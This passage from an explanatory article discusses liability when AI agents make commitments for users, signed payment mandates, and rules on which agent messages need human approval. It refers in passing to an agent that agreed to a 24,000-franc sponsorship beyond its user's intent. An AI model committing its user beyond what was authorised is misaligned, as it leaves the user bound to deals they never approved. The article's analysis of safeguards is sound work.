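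Such claims currently face obstacles. One is terms of service like Instinct's, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users, because they may be unconscionable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Someone in Heyneman's position would therefore have no claim under it, though someone whose agent destroyed their family photos might.

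### Records of what the user authorised

Many of these disputes arise because the recipient cannot see what the user allowed. Companies are developing protocols that let an agent prove its authority to the recipient. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses signed statements called mandates. When the user is present for a purchase, they approve the exact items and price, and a device signs the approval with a secret cryptographic key. When the agent will make the purchase later, the user signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The seller can then check that the mandate was signed with the user's key and that nobody has changed it.

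Unlike an action log, a mandate records what the agent was allowed to do. If Heyneman's agent had carried a mandate with a limit of 4,000 francs, the businessman would have known that it could not agree to 24,000, and any claim of apparent authority would have failed. The mandate would also protect the businessman, since Heyneman couldn't later deny a deal within the limit.

If the mandate displays the limit, a seller who learns that the agent may spend 4,000 francs has little reason to ask for 3,000. The agent could instead reveal only whether a particular offer is within its authority, though a seller might work out the limit by trying several prices. The user could also sign each final agreement, but that brings back the approval step.

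A signature doesn't prove that the user understood what they signed. Robb's "allow always" could have become a valid mandate to send his address to anyone who made an offer. These protocols also concern purchases, while most emails and texts that make promises have no standard place for a mandate. In August, International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported that an industry body with 40 members governs the standard agents use to spend money, and that Washington had issued no rules of its own. People who receive agents' messages, such as landlords, dinner hosts and conference organisers, may therefore wait a long time for a similar standard.

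### Which messages to hold

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends matching human oversight to the risk of an action and how easily it can be reversed. An email cannot be reliably recalled, but whether its effects can be reversed depends partly on the law. A question about prices commits the user to nothing, the user can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, and an acceptance can create a contract at once.

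An agent could therefore ask organisers about prices without approval, but get its user's approval for offers above a small sum and for every acceptance that involves money or a lasting obligation. The amount alone is a poor test of risk, because a message giving notice on a flat costs nothing to send but may leave the user without a home. The agent would also have to recognise acceptances in informal language, since "Sounds great, count us in" can be as binding as a signature.

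With such a rule, Heyneman's agent could have texted people in Davos all night, and he would have woken up to an offer of a 24,000-franc sponsorship that he could turn down.
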